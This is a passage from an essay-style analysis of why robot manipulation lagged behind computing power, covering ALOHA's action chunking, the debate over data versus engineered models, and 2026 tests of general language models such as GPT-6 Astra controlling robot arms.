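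Robots with cameras and no touch sensors have already done some delicate work. ALOHA's learned policies use images from four webcams, two of them on the wrists, and the robot's joint positions. They put a battery into a remote control in 24 of 25 attempts, which requires holding the remote still while pushing against a spring. They can also control force somewhat. When the operator pushes a small arm further than the robot's arm can follow, the robot's motors press harder. The recordings contain the operator's intended position, so a network that copies it also copies some of the pressure. Dyna Robotics' success with a lockbox key also grew with the amount of human video, which doesn't record touch.

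The evidence on touch sensors is less clear. The PR2 could detect a slipping object and tighten its grip, but it still needed Evans to tell it what to pick up. OpenAI's hand and DexMani used little or no touch data by design. Researchers are developing better ways to record touch. Brooks praises an MIT device in which a person's fingers drive a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes volunteers who chop vegetables and pour liquids while sensors record their fingertip pressure, muscle movements and gaze. Russ Tedrake, one of the MIT researchers most enthusiastic about learning from data, agrees with Brooks that robots will need to sense force and touch.

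Missing touch sensors are a poor explanation for robots' failure to do household chores in 2010. Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots to dust and carry out rubbish, and remote operators already had a robot dusting in 2008. Missing sensors may explain more of the delay as robots move on to harder work, since Brooks may well be right that a humanoid needs touch to match a skilled factory worker.

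### Two seconds at a time

The programs were not good enough for simple chores, even if the bodies were. Roboticists had been training neural networks to copy people since the 1980s, but small errors continued to compound. A robot that copies one small movement at a time will eventually drift a few millimetres away from anything in its recordings. It has no example of what to do there, so its next movement is worse. At 50 commands a second, a ten-second task takes 500 commands. If each command had a 1 percent chance of starting a drift that ruined the attempt, the robot would finish fewer than one attempt in a hundred (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007).

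Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of chances for error with ACT, a method that uses images of the scene to predict a whole sequence of movements, called a chunk. With chunks of 100 movements, or two seconds, a ten-second task needs only five decisions. Chunks also help with pauses. When an operator stops moving, the recording contains a run of nearly identical images, and a network that predicts one movement at a time may learn to stay still indefinitely. A chunk can contain both the pause and the movement that follows.

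In simulation, average success rose from 1 percent when the system predicted one movement at a time to 44 percent when it predicted chunks of 100. Success fell slightly with much longer chunks, because the robot then moved for too long without looking. The full method also predicts a new chunk at every step and averages the overlapping predictions, which smooths the motion and raised success by about 3 percentage points.

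The other difficulty is that people never do a task the same way twice. If half the recordings pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that averages them will drive the arm into the cup. During training, ACT gives the policy a short numerical summary of how the person moved in each recording, so that it doesn't have to blend different styles. When the robot is in use, ACT fixes the summary at a neutral value. Removing the summary from training cut the success rate in simulation from 35.3 to 2 percent with human recordings, but made almost no difference with recordings made by a program that always moved in the same way.

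Diffusion Policy, another method from 2023, deals with the same problem by borrowing a technique from image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded sequences of movements, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. In use, the robot starts with pure noise, and the network uses the camera images to remove a little of it at a time until a clean sequence of movements remains. Different starting noise can lead the robot to the left or the right of the cup, but each result is one complete route rather than an average of the two. According to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, the large robot models of 2025 still predict short sequences of movements in much this way.

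The table gives ALOHA's results on real objects. The policies trained on 50 recordings per task, or 100 for the velcro tie.

| Task | Successes in 25 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Put a battery into a remote control | 24 | 96% |
| Put a shoe on a model foot and fasten it | 23 | 92% |
| Open a ziploc bag | 22 | 88% |
| Open the lid of a small sauce cup | 21 | 84% |
| Cut a piece of tape and hang it on a box | 16 | 64% |
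| Thread a velcro cable tie through its own loop | 5 | 20% |

Zhao and colleagues tried four earlier methods on the battery and the bag, and the best of those on the other four tasks. None finished a single attempt. With 25 attempts each, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between zero and 24 successes is not due to chance. The velcro tie failed mainly because the cameras could hardly see a black tie against a black table, so touch might have helped.

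These are narrow skills. Each task had its own network, trained from scratch, and the object usually started somewhere along the same 15-centimetre line. ALOHA showed that cheap arms could learn delicate work from 10 to 20 minutes of recordings, but not that the skills would transfer to other bags or tables.

### Code or data?

ALOHA and its successors persuaded many roboticists, but not all, that recordings would solve most of the remaining problems. In May 2025 six roboticists debated the question at the field's largest research conference, in Atlanta. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in Science Robotics that August, presents their arguments. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for relying on data. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul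 National University argued for mathematical models.

Rus argued that equations from physics work in controlled settings and fail outside them, and that nobody can write down the equations for folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added recordings of other tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers previously had to program. In Praxis Currents' *The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, Garg argued that an incomplete model can exclude the best solution before the search has begun. He also noted that people built steam engines before they understood thermodynamics, a point similar to Moravec's 1976 comparison with early aviation. Garg considered data necessary but left open whether it is sufficient.

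On the other side, Kaelbling warned that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't." Billard said that robots meet endless variety and have little data, so the value of each recording depends on how much new information it adds. Park worried about the last fraction of a percent, where a rare failure can be catastrophic. Their concern fits the record of driverless cars, which still had trouble with construction zones in 2026.

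The debate is weaker evidence of a divided field than it seems. According to *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (Grassmann, 2025), the speakers argued assigned positions, and all six personally favoured some mixture. Wang (2025), who attended, had the impression that most of the audience leaned towards "false".

Goldberg, who moderated, made the most practical proposal. In the editorial that contains his estimate of the 100,000-year data gap, he urges companies to combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. An engineer divides a problem into modules, such as locating a parcel, planning a path to it and controlling the motors, and can test and replace each one separately. A robot built this way can become reliable enough to sell before anyone has enough data for a fully learned one. The data it collects at work then improves it and helps it learn related jobs. Ambi's parcel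 sorters run this way, and a person helps when they drop a package, which happens a few times an hour. Goldberg has been told that Waymo also combines the two approaches.

Although Goldberg co-founded Ambi, he accepts that learned systems will eventually surpass engineering and disputes only when. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that humanoids would not be working as surgeons or butlers in two, five or even ten years.

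His plan works best when each job leads naturally to the next, as driving in a city leads to driving on a freeway. Not every job does. For example, manufacturers learned little about picking things up from two decades of selling robot vacuums. Since he wrote, companies have also found that they can get data on household work from recordings of people, before they have a robot worth selling.

### The bitter lesson

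Goldberg's concession was to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who published an essay called *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019. Sutton wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computing power had eventually beaten programs with researchers' own knowledge built in. The built-in knowledge had made those programs more complicated and harder to scale up. Brooks replied six days later that the winning systems had not learned everything themselves. In image recognition, for example, people had designed the network to recognise a cat equally well anywhere in the picture.

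ALOHA partly supports both sides. Zhao and colleagues thought it would take a great deal of work for each task to model details such as how the sauce cup tips and how its lid bends, as a traditional engineer would have done. They thought it was much simpler to learn the movements directly from the images, as Sutton would have advised. But a network that copied one movement at a time almost always failed. People had to think of copying movements in chunks, and more chips would not have produced that idea. It concerned how to learn from recordings in general, not how cups behave, so Sutton could accept it without changing his position much.

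Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, called robotics "the final frontier of the bitter lesson". He pointed out that general methods need data as well as computing power, a need that Sutton's essay doesn't emphasize. Developers can't download robot data from the internet, so they have to produce it. He also thought that moving a robot to a new environment was harder than moving a language model to a new language. Sutton's lesson may therefore hold for robots, but it predicts only which methods will win once there is enough computing power and experience, not how long the ideas or the experience will take to arrive.

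### Could someone have built ALOHA in 2013?

ALOHA is a good test of whether chips or ideas were the obstacle, because it used little computing power. Its network has about 80 million parameters and trained in around five hours on one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti. At the card's usual rated speed, that is about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/400,000 of the compute used for GR00T N1.5's robot-specific training. Running the policy takes even less computing power. The card produced two seconds of actions in a hundredth of a second, so without the averaging step, a computer 200 times slower could have produced actions fast enough. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) describes running a compressed version of ACT on one of Nvidia's entry-level robot computers.

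The best gaming cards of 2013 were about a third as fast as the one Zhao and colleagues used, so training would still have taken less than a day, though the older cards had less memory.

| Part of ALOHA | Date | Did it depend on growing computing power? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms that copy an operator's arms | by 1953 | no |
| A neural network that learns to steer from camera images | 1988 | very little |
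| The deep network that processes ALOHA's images | 2015 | yes |
| The technique for summarising how a person moved | 2015 | partly |
| The transformer, the network design that predicts the chunks | 2017 | yes |
| Predicting long chunks of movement in this way | 2023 | no |

A team in 2013 would have lacked the three parts that date from 2015 and 2017, but it might still have made some progress. Zhao and colleagues added action chunking to a plain image network and to a method that looks up the most similar recorded scenes. Both improved a good deal but stayed well behind ACT. A 2013 version would probably have beaten everything else at the time but failed at the harder tasks.

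By 2018 every part except action chunking was available, and Nvidia was already selling the gaming card later used for ALOHA, so computing power cannot explain the five-year delay that followed. It Can Think attributes the delay to good robot arms being expensive and awkward to use. A single research arm cost about $30,000, so hardly anyone could collect many recordings, and ALOHA mattered mainly because it made collecting them easy. On that account, the missing idea was partly low-cost engineering with cheap motors, webcams and 3D-printed fingers.

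The earlier delay, from 2013 to 2018, fits Moravec's view better. Neural networks took over image recognition only around 2012, when faster chips let researchers train them on large collections of pictures. Before that, few roboticists had reason to trust a network with raw camera images. Researchers in vision and language then used much more computing power to develop better networks, and roboticists adopted them a few years later at almost no cost. Ideas were missing, as McCarthy argued, but computing power helped people find them, as Moravec expected, often in fields outside robotics.

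Missing ideas and unsuitable equipment delayed robots that could do a single practised task by perhaps five to ten years after adequate chips became affordable. They explain less of the trouble robots have in unfamiliar homes. In 2023, a robot using ALOHA's method could learn to open one kind of bag from 50 recordings, but Figure needed a huge collection of human recordings to reach 56 percent on three chores in other people's houses.

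## Do large general-purpose AI models bring robot skills with them?

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen needs to recognise a dish rack and know that wet plates go in it. Models can learn little of this from recordings of robot arms, but a lot from text and pictures on the internet. Researchers have tried to bring that knowledge to robots in two ways. One is to take a model that already handles images and text and train it further to output movements, which led to robot models such as π0.5 and Helix. The other is to leave the model unchanged and let it operate the robot, much as a person does by remote control. This second method worked poorly until September 2026.

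### From captions to commands

Google's SayCan system used a language model as a planner in 2022. The model could work out that cleaning up a spill means getting a rag and going to the spill (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Separate software had to make the robot pick up the rag, which turned out to be harder.

A year later, Google researchers trained a single network to do both. They started with a model that could read images and text, and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given a camera image and an instruction, the new model, RT-2, wrote the gripper's next position and rotation as a row of numbers, just as it would write a sentence. Roboticists call this a vision-language-action model. Some of the original model's knowledge remained after the extra training. The project page, *RT2*, shows the robot handling a ketchup bottle and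 a banana, which did not appear in the robot data for that test. One version writes a short plan in words before it writes the movement.

RT-2 had two weaknesses that its successors only partly overcame. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, needed four AI chips outside the robot and still produced only one to three commands a second. Models of this kind also tend to need new recordings for each new setting. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) cites tests in which success fell from 95 percent to below 30 percent after modest changes to the scene.

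### Taking the operator's seat

Direct control avoids the robot training. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls a simulated two-armed robot. Astra receives the joint positions and pictures from cameras on the robot's head and each wrist, but no depth measurements or list of object locations. It replies with a target position, orientation and gripper opening for one or both hands. Standard planning software then calculates a path for every joint and moves the arm. Astra gets new pictures and a report on whether the movement worked, and chooses the next target.

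The model therefore does the job of the remote operator who steered a robot through the dusting in 2008. It has to judge from pictures where things are and what to do next, but it doesn't have to work out how to move the robot's joints.

A model can also control a robot indirectly, by writing a program for the robot to run for a given task. The program may call ready-made functions for finding or grasping objects, and the results depend heavily on how much those functions do.

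### Good plans, poor eyes

In early 2026, CaP-X, a study by researchers at Nvidia, Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, had twelve leading models write robot-control code for seven tasks, from lifting a cube to using two arms together. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, none matched human-written programs in a single attempt. The models succeeded far more often when they could use a command such as "grasp object X and lift it" than when they had to assemble the same action from its parts (finding the object's outline in the image, measuring its distance, choosing a grip, calculating the joint angles).

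Showing the models the camera images made the results worse. Having a second model describe the scene in words and, after each step, report what had changed worked better. The researchers also added a library of functions saved from successful programs, and had the system write nine candidate programs at once and merge them. With these additions, the system matched or beat human-written code on four of the seven tasks, without any training on robots.

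Tsui and colleagues removed the need to see by giving Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in CaP-X, the exact position of every object in a simulator. The model wrote a script, ran it, read the result and rewrote the script until it worked or the model gave up. It solved 84.9 percent of the 120 tasks in LIBERO, a standard benchmark. This suggests that planning was already fairly good and that seeing was a large part of the problem. The score overstates the model's ability, though, because a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and a real robot can't start again after breaking a glass. Even with exact positions, the model never inserted a peg in a hole.

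### A block in a bowl

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promoted the model's skill at science, software and operating a computer. Roboticists noticed in the demonstrations that Astra could also build detailed 3D models of objects such as a car's transmission. The following week, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, posted a video of Astra using a robot arm that costs about $150 to paint pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra looked at each finished picture and made corrections in the next, and by the last attempt the towers and cables were clear.

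The best-known early test came from Robocurve, which connected Astra to two real robot arms with three cameras. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 managed it in 8. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20 attempts. It usually found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it to the right place, then failed to push it in. The percentages are rough with so few attempts, but the difference between the two tasks is real. Astra's true success rate is very likely above 75 percent with the block and below about 32 percent with the puzzle piece.

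The same contrast appears on a larger scale in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra completed 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.5 percent, and ranked ahead of all 40 publicly listed robot policies. The model that Ma and colleagues trained on 50,000 hours of human video scored 14 percent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored under 1 percent, so nearly all of the ability appeared between one model and the next. The table compares Astra with a specialised model that ranked seventh, using four of the benchmark's five groups of tasks.

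| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Hy-Embodied-0.5 (specialised) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 8.0% | 0% |

Astra did far better than the specialised model on tasks that require a robot to handle something new or remember what it saw. It did worse on precise work and on long chores, where one fumbled grip can make all the later steps fail.

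The most frequently quoted figures come from Nvidia, whose researchers tested Astra in several roles on RoboLab-120, a simulated set of 120 tasks, according to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). Astra succeeded 66.3 percent of the time when it chose the movements by itself, and 74.8 percent with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which let it keep notes and use other software. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reports that the best specialised model scored 51.0 percent. Vague instructions made little difference to Astra's results with Codex, which matters because people rarely give precise instructions at home.

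According to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that switching his laboratory's system to Astra had raised all its benchmark scores to "about 99%" overnight. This can't be true of RoboLab-120, where his team's published scores are much lower, but it may well be true of older tests that specialised models had already nearly solved.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared the two ways of using Astra on one real robot. The robot had to find a named object among three and put it in the correct one of two containers. A control program written by Astra succeeded in 30 percent of 20 scenes. When Astra steered the arm itself, looking as it went, it succeeded in 90 percent. The program failed almost every time with oddly shaped objects such as clamps, because a program has to provide for such cases in advance and this one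 did not. Toropov works for Toloka, which sells training data, so the company has no obvious interest in showing that robots can do without such data.

### Two months later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the robotics company XDOF tested it on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for the September model. The robot picked up bread with tongs in 90 percent of attempts, up from 10 percent. It also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Both tasks need two hands working together on something that keeps changing shape, and no model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier trials of this test.

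Specialised robots trained on laundry had been handling it for some time. The new model's results are remarkable because nobody prepared it for ropes, shirts or tongs.

Language models can control a simulated humanoid robot, but not yet reliably. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), they controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, in ten tasks. For each task, a model had five practice runs, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

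Success varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. The cart task requires the part to be fully seated, so precise fitting is now possible, at least in simulation and after practice. But in 90 attempts by all the models together, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No laundry ended up in the washing machine. Buyers want robots that can do chores like these, and Figure's specialised robot succeeds more often than not at folding towels and making beds in real houses.

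In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that ranks robot policies across many benchmarks, measured the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time. On five benchmarks, that share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026 and then to 43 percent in the next three months. On precision tasks, where the company had seen no measurable progress for a year, the leading policy's odds rose 21-fold. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking. Three months is a short period to project from, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

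### Ten seconds between movements

The new models are slow. In XDOF's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took an average of 10.1 seconds to choose its next movements, down from 15 for the September model. The small network in Figure's Helix sends about 2,000 commands in 10 seconds. A robot can wait that long to pick up a block from a table, but not to catch a cup that has started to tip. Someone also had Astra set the joint positions of a simulated four-legged robot 50 times per simulated second, the usual rate for walking. Five seconds of walking took 250 separate answers, and the simulation had to stop after every command.

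Direct control is also expensive for what it does. Toropov put the cost at about $5 per attempt, which at $25 an hour would pay a person for twelve minutes, long enough to clear the whole table many times. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Robocurve's simpler test cost less, at $0.94 a run for Astra and $2.12 for Fable 5.1. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robot maker Galbot, reports that 50 attempts at RoboDojo tasks used 1.13 billion tokens. That is about 23 million tokens per attempt, which would take a person about seven weeks to read without stopping. Much of this text is probably the same history, which the model rereads before each movement.

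These costs could make too little computing power a stronger explanation for the lag than it looked a year ago. By Moravec's figures, and even judging by the size of Helix, a robot can now carry enough computing power for its work. But Astra is far too large to run on a robot. If household work needs a model of that size, each robot needs a share of a data centre, which isn't cheap yet.

Galbot found that it helped to have Astra choose what to do and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 make many of the movements. This cut token use by nearly half, and the pair succeeded in 48 percent of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Astra was weakest at controlling separate fingers, because it coordinated their contacts with the object poorly. It was strongest at navigation, following spoken-style directions through simulated buildings with 92 percent success. Earlier robots, too, were better at moving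 around than at handling objects.

### What was Astra trained on?

Accounts of Astra disagree about where its robot skills came from. 机器之心 describes it as a general model with no special training for robots, and 徐 says it was not made for robots. Vedder attributes its ability to control robots to pretraining on both first-person video of people and recordings of teleoperated robots, and writes that it was the first public model of its kind to be pretrained on both.

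These statements may not conflict, because a model can have robot recordings in its pretraining data without anyone adapting it to a particular arm. There is good evidence that the testers did not adapt Astra, but the wider claim that it learned nothing from robots is not well supported. Vedder's claim isn't well supported either. His only source is Robocurve's test, which measured what Astra could do and cannot show what was in its training data. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed whether that data included robot recordings.

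Circumstantial evidence points both ways on whether OpenAI trained its model on robot data. According to 未尽研究, OpenAI rebuilt a humanoid laboratory in early 2025 and collected a great deal of data there, so it had suitable recordings. A new kind of training data might also explain why the RoboDojo score rose from under 1 percent to 22 percent in one generation. But the model also made large gains in 3D modelling and in operating computers, which likewise depend on judging where things are. The skill is not confined to OpenAI, either. Fan considers Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 slightly better than Astra on his laboratory's robot tests, and 未尽研究 reports that the team behind Anthropic's robot experiments regards such skills as a by-product of general ability that needs no special training.

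General training probably accounts for much of the skill, and robot recordings may account for some. Internet video used to train a model very likely includes some footage of hands filmed from a head-mounted camera.

Whether Astra trained on robot recordings determines how to divide the credit between computing power and data. If it had none, then a larger model, trained with more compute on the data that everyone already uses, learned to guide a gripper as a side effect. Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap would matter less than he thought, and Astra would be the best example in robotics so far for the hardware claim. If OpenAI instead trained Astra on a large stock of teleoperation recordings, then Astra is a larger model of the kind that Figure and Generalist AI have built, and it supports the view that a lack of recordings held robots back.

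Even in the first case, the skills would depend on text and pictures from the internet as well as on computing power. In the second case, computing power would still matter alongside the data, because small models stop improving on large collections of recordings. A laboratory could tell the two cases apart by training the same model with and without the robot data, as Figure did when it left out Index. Only a few companies could afford this experiment at Astra's scale.

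### Every connected robot

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that the important change is how quickly robot skills could spread. Today an engineering team usually fits a model to one type of robot and installs it on the machine, which is slow and happens only when somebody decides to do it. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) imagines a language model in a data centre using robots as it already uses calculators and web browsers. The robot would only have to let the model read its sensors and send it commands. It would need no new chips, sensors or motors, so a software update could make an existing robot intelligent overnight. Every improvement to the model would then reach all connected robots at once.

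Isola grants that such robots still perform far worse than purpose-built systems, that the delay between commands is long, and that reliability matters most where mistakes are dangerous. He also points out that a hacker can use the same connection that lets a model steer a robot. He suspects that the technical limits can be overcome.

If he is right, one part of the lag between hardware and useful software would shrink from years to days. But the update can only help robots already in use, and most robots in people's homes are vacuum cleaners without arms, which can't empty a bin whatever software they run. The first effects would therefore be in factories, warehouses and laboratories, where robot arms are common and many of them repeat one programmed movement all day.

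Some of the sceptics' objections have weakened more than others. Critics in September and October named precision, two-handed work, cost and speed as the weak points. By late November the models had tied a knot and fitted parts onto a cart, so the first two limits look temporary. Speed has improved by a third. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that models like Astra won't "just take over everything", because they react too slowly to sudden changes and a robot needs something on board in case its internet connection fails. Even a large gain in skill would not answer that objection. 未尽研究 adds that Astra focuses on the instruction and can overlook unintended changes to the surroundings along the way. For example, a robot told to fetch the salt might knock over the wine.

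Roboticists are split. In late September, about a third of people at IROS, one of the field's main conferences, thought that language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general and specialised models to divide the work, and the rest thought that general models would never really cope with the physical world. These proportions are one investor's impression, reported by 未尽研究. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group and its product division, because its general models could do robot tasks without specially developed systems.

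### Models as robot engineers

Language models can also speed up robotics by doing engineers' work. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees who knew little about robots try to make a robot dog do various tasks. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the team that could ask Claude for help got more done, and faster, than the team that had only the internet. In later tests, Anthropic let its models choose among levels of control: commanding the motors directly, writing a controller, training one from scratch by reinforcement learning, or giving directions to a network already trained to walk.

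In Toropov's experience, Astra wrote a complete control program, from finding objects to planning the arm's path, in a couple of evenings with one engineer. The same job used to take several engineers several months. The program was not very good, but a team that can get one this quickly can discard it and try another.

Models can also produce training material for other robot policies. One researcher gave Astra video and movement data from a real robot, and it worked out the camera positions, rebuilt the scene and estimated the physical properties for a simulator. This is the first step of the plan Vedder hopes will succeed, and until now it has taken skilled people a lot of time. Tsui and colleagues suggest using their system's successful scripts as training examples. The CaP-X team used a simulator to train a small language model to write better robot programs. The model's success rate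 at stacking cubes rose from 4 to 44 percent in simulation, and it reached 76 percent on a real arm without further training. It transferred easily to the real arm because it worked with functions for finding and gripping objects and never had to interpret camera images itself.

This makes the hardware claim truer than it was, as a rough calculation shows. Each version of a robot policy might need 50 hours of training, 14 hours of physical tests and 300 hours of programming (about two months of one engineer's work), for a total of 364 hours. Infinitely fast chips would once have removed only the training time, leaving 314 hours. If a model can do the programming in six hours, the total falls to 70, most of it computation that better chips would shorten. Programming time, which used to depend on how many engineers a company could hire, now depends increasingly on how much computing it can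 buy.

This also bears on Hanson's finding that Moravec's toy model of AI research lacks a rule for how successful trials depend on people and machines. If machines can do the people's work, that rule becomes simpler, and the number of attempts grows with computing power.

The physical tests still take 14 hours, however, because a model can design an experiment and analyse the results but can't make the robot's trials run faster. Robots might eventually reset their own experiments, so nobody would have to be paid to do it, but the trials would take just as long.

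AI engineers also arrived too late to explain what happened before 2025. For most of the period since Moravec's first forecast date, people had to write robot software because cheap computing could not do it. To apply the hardware claim to robots, a forecaster would have had to estimate when computers could train a general model good enough to write that software. The price of a chip that fits in a robot would have been little help with that estimate.
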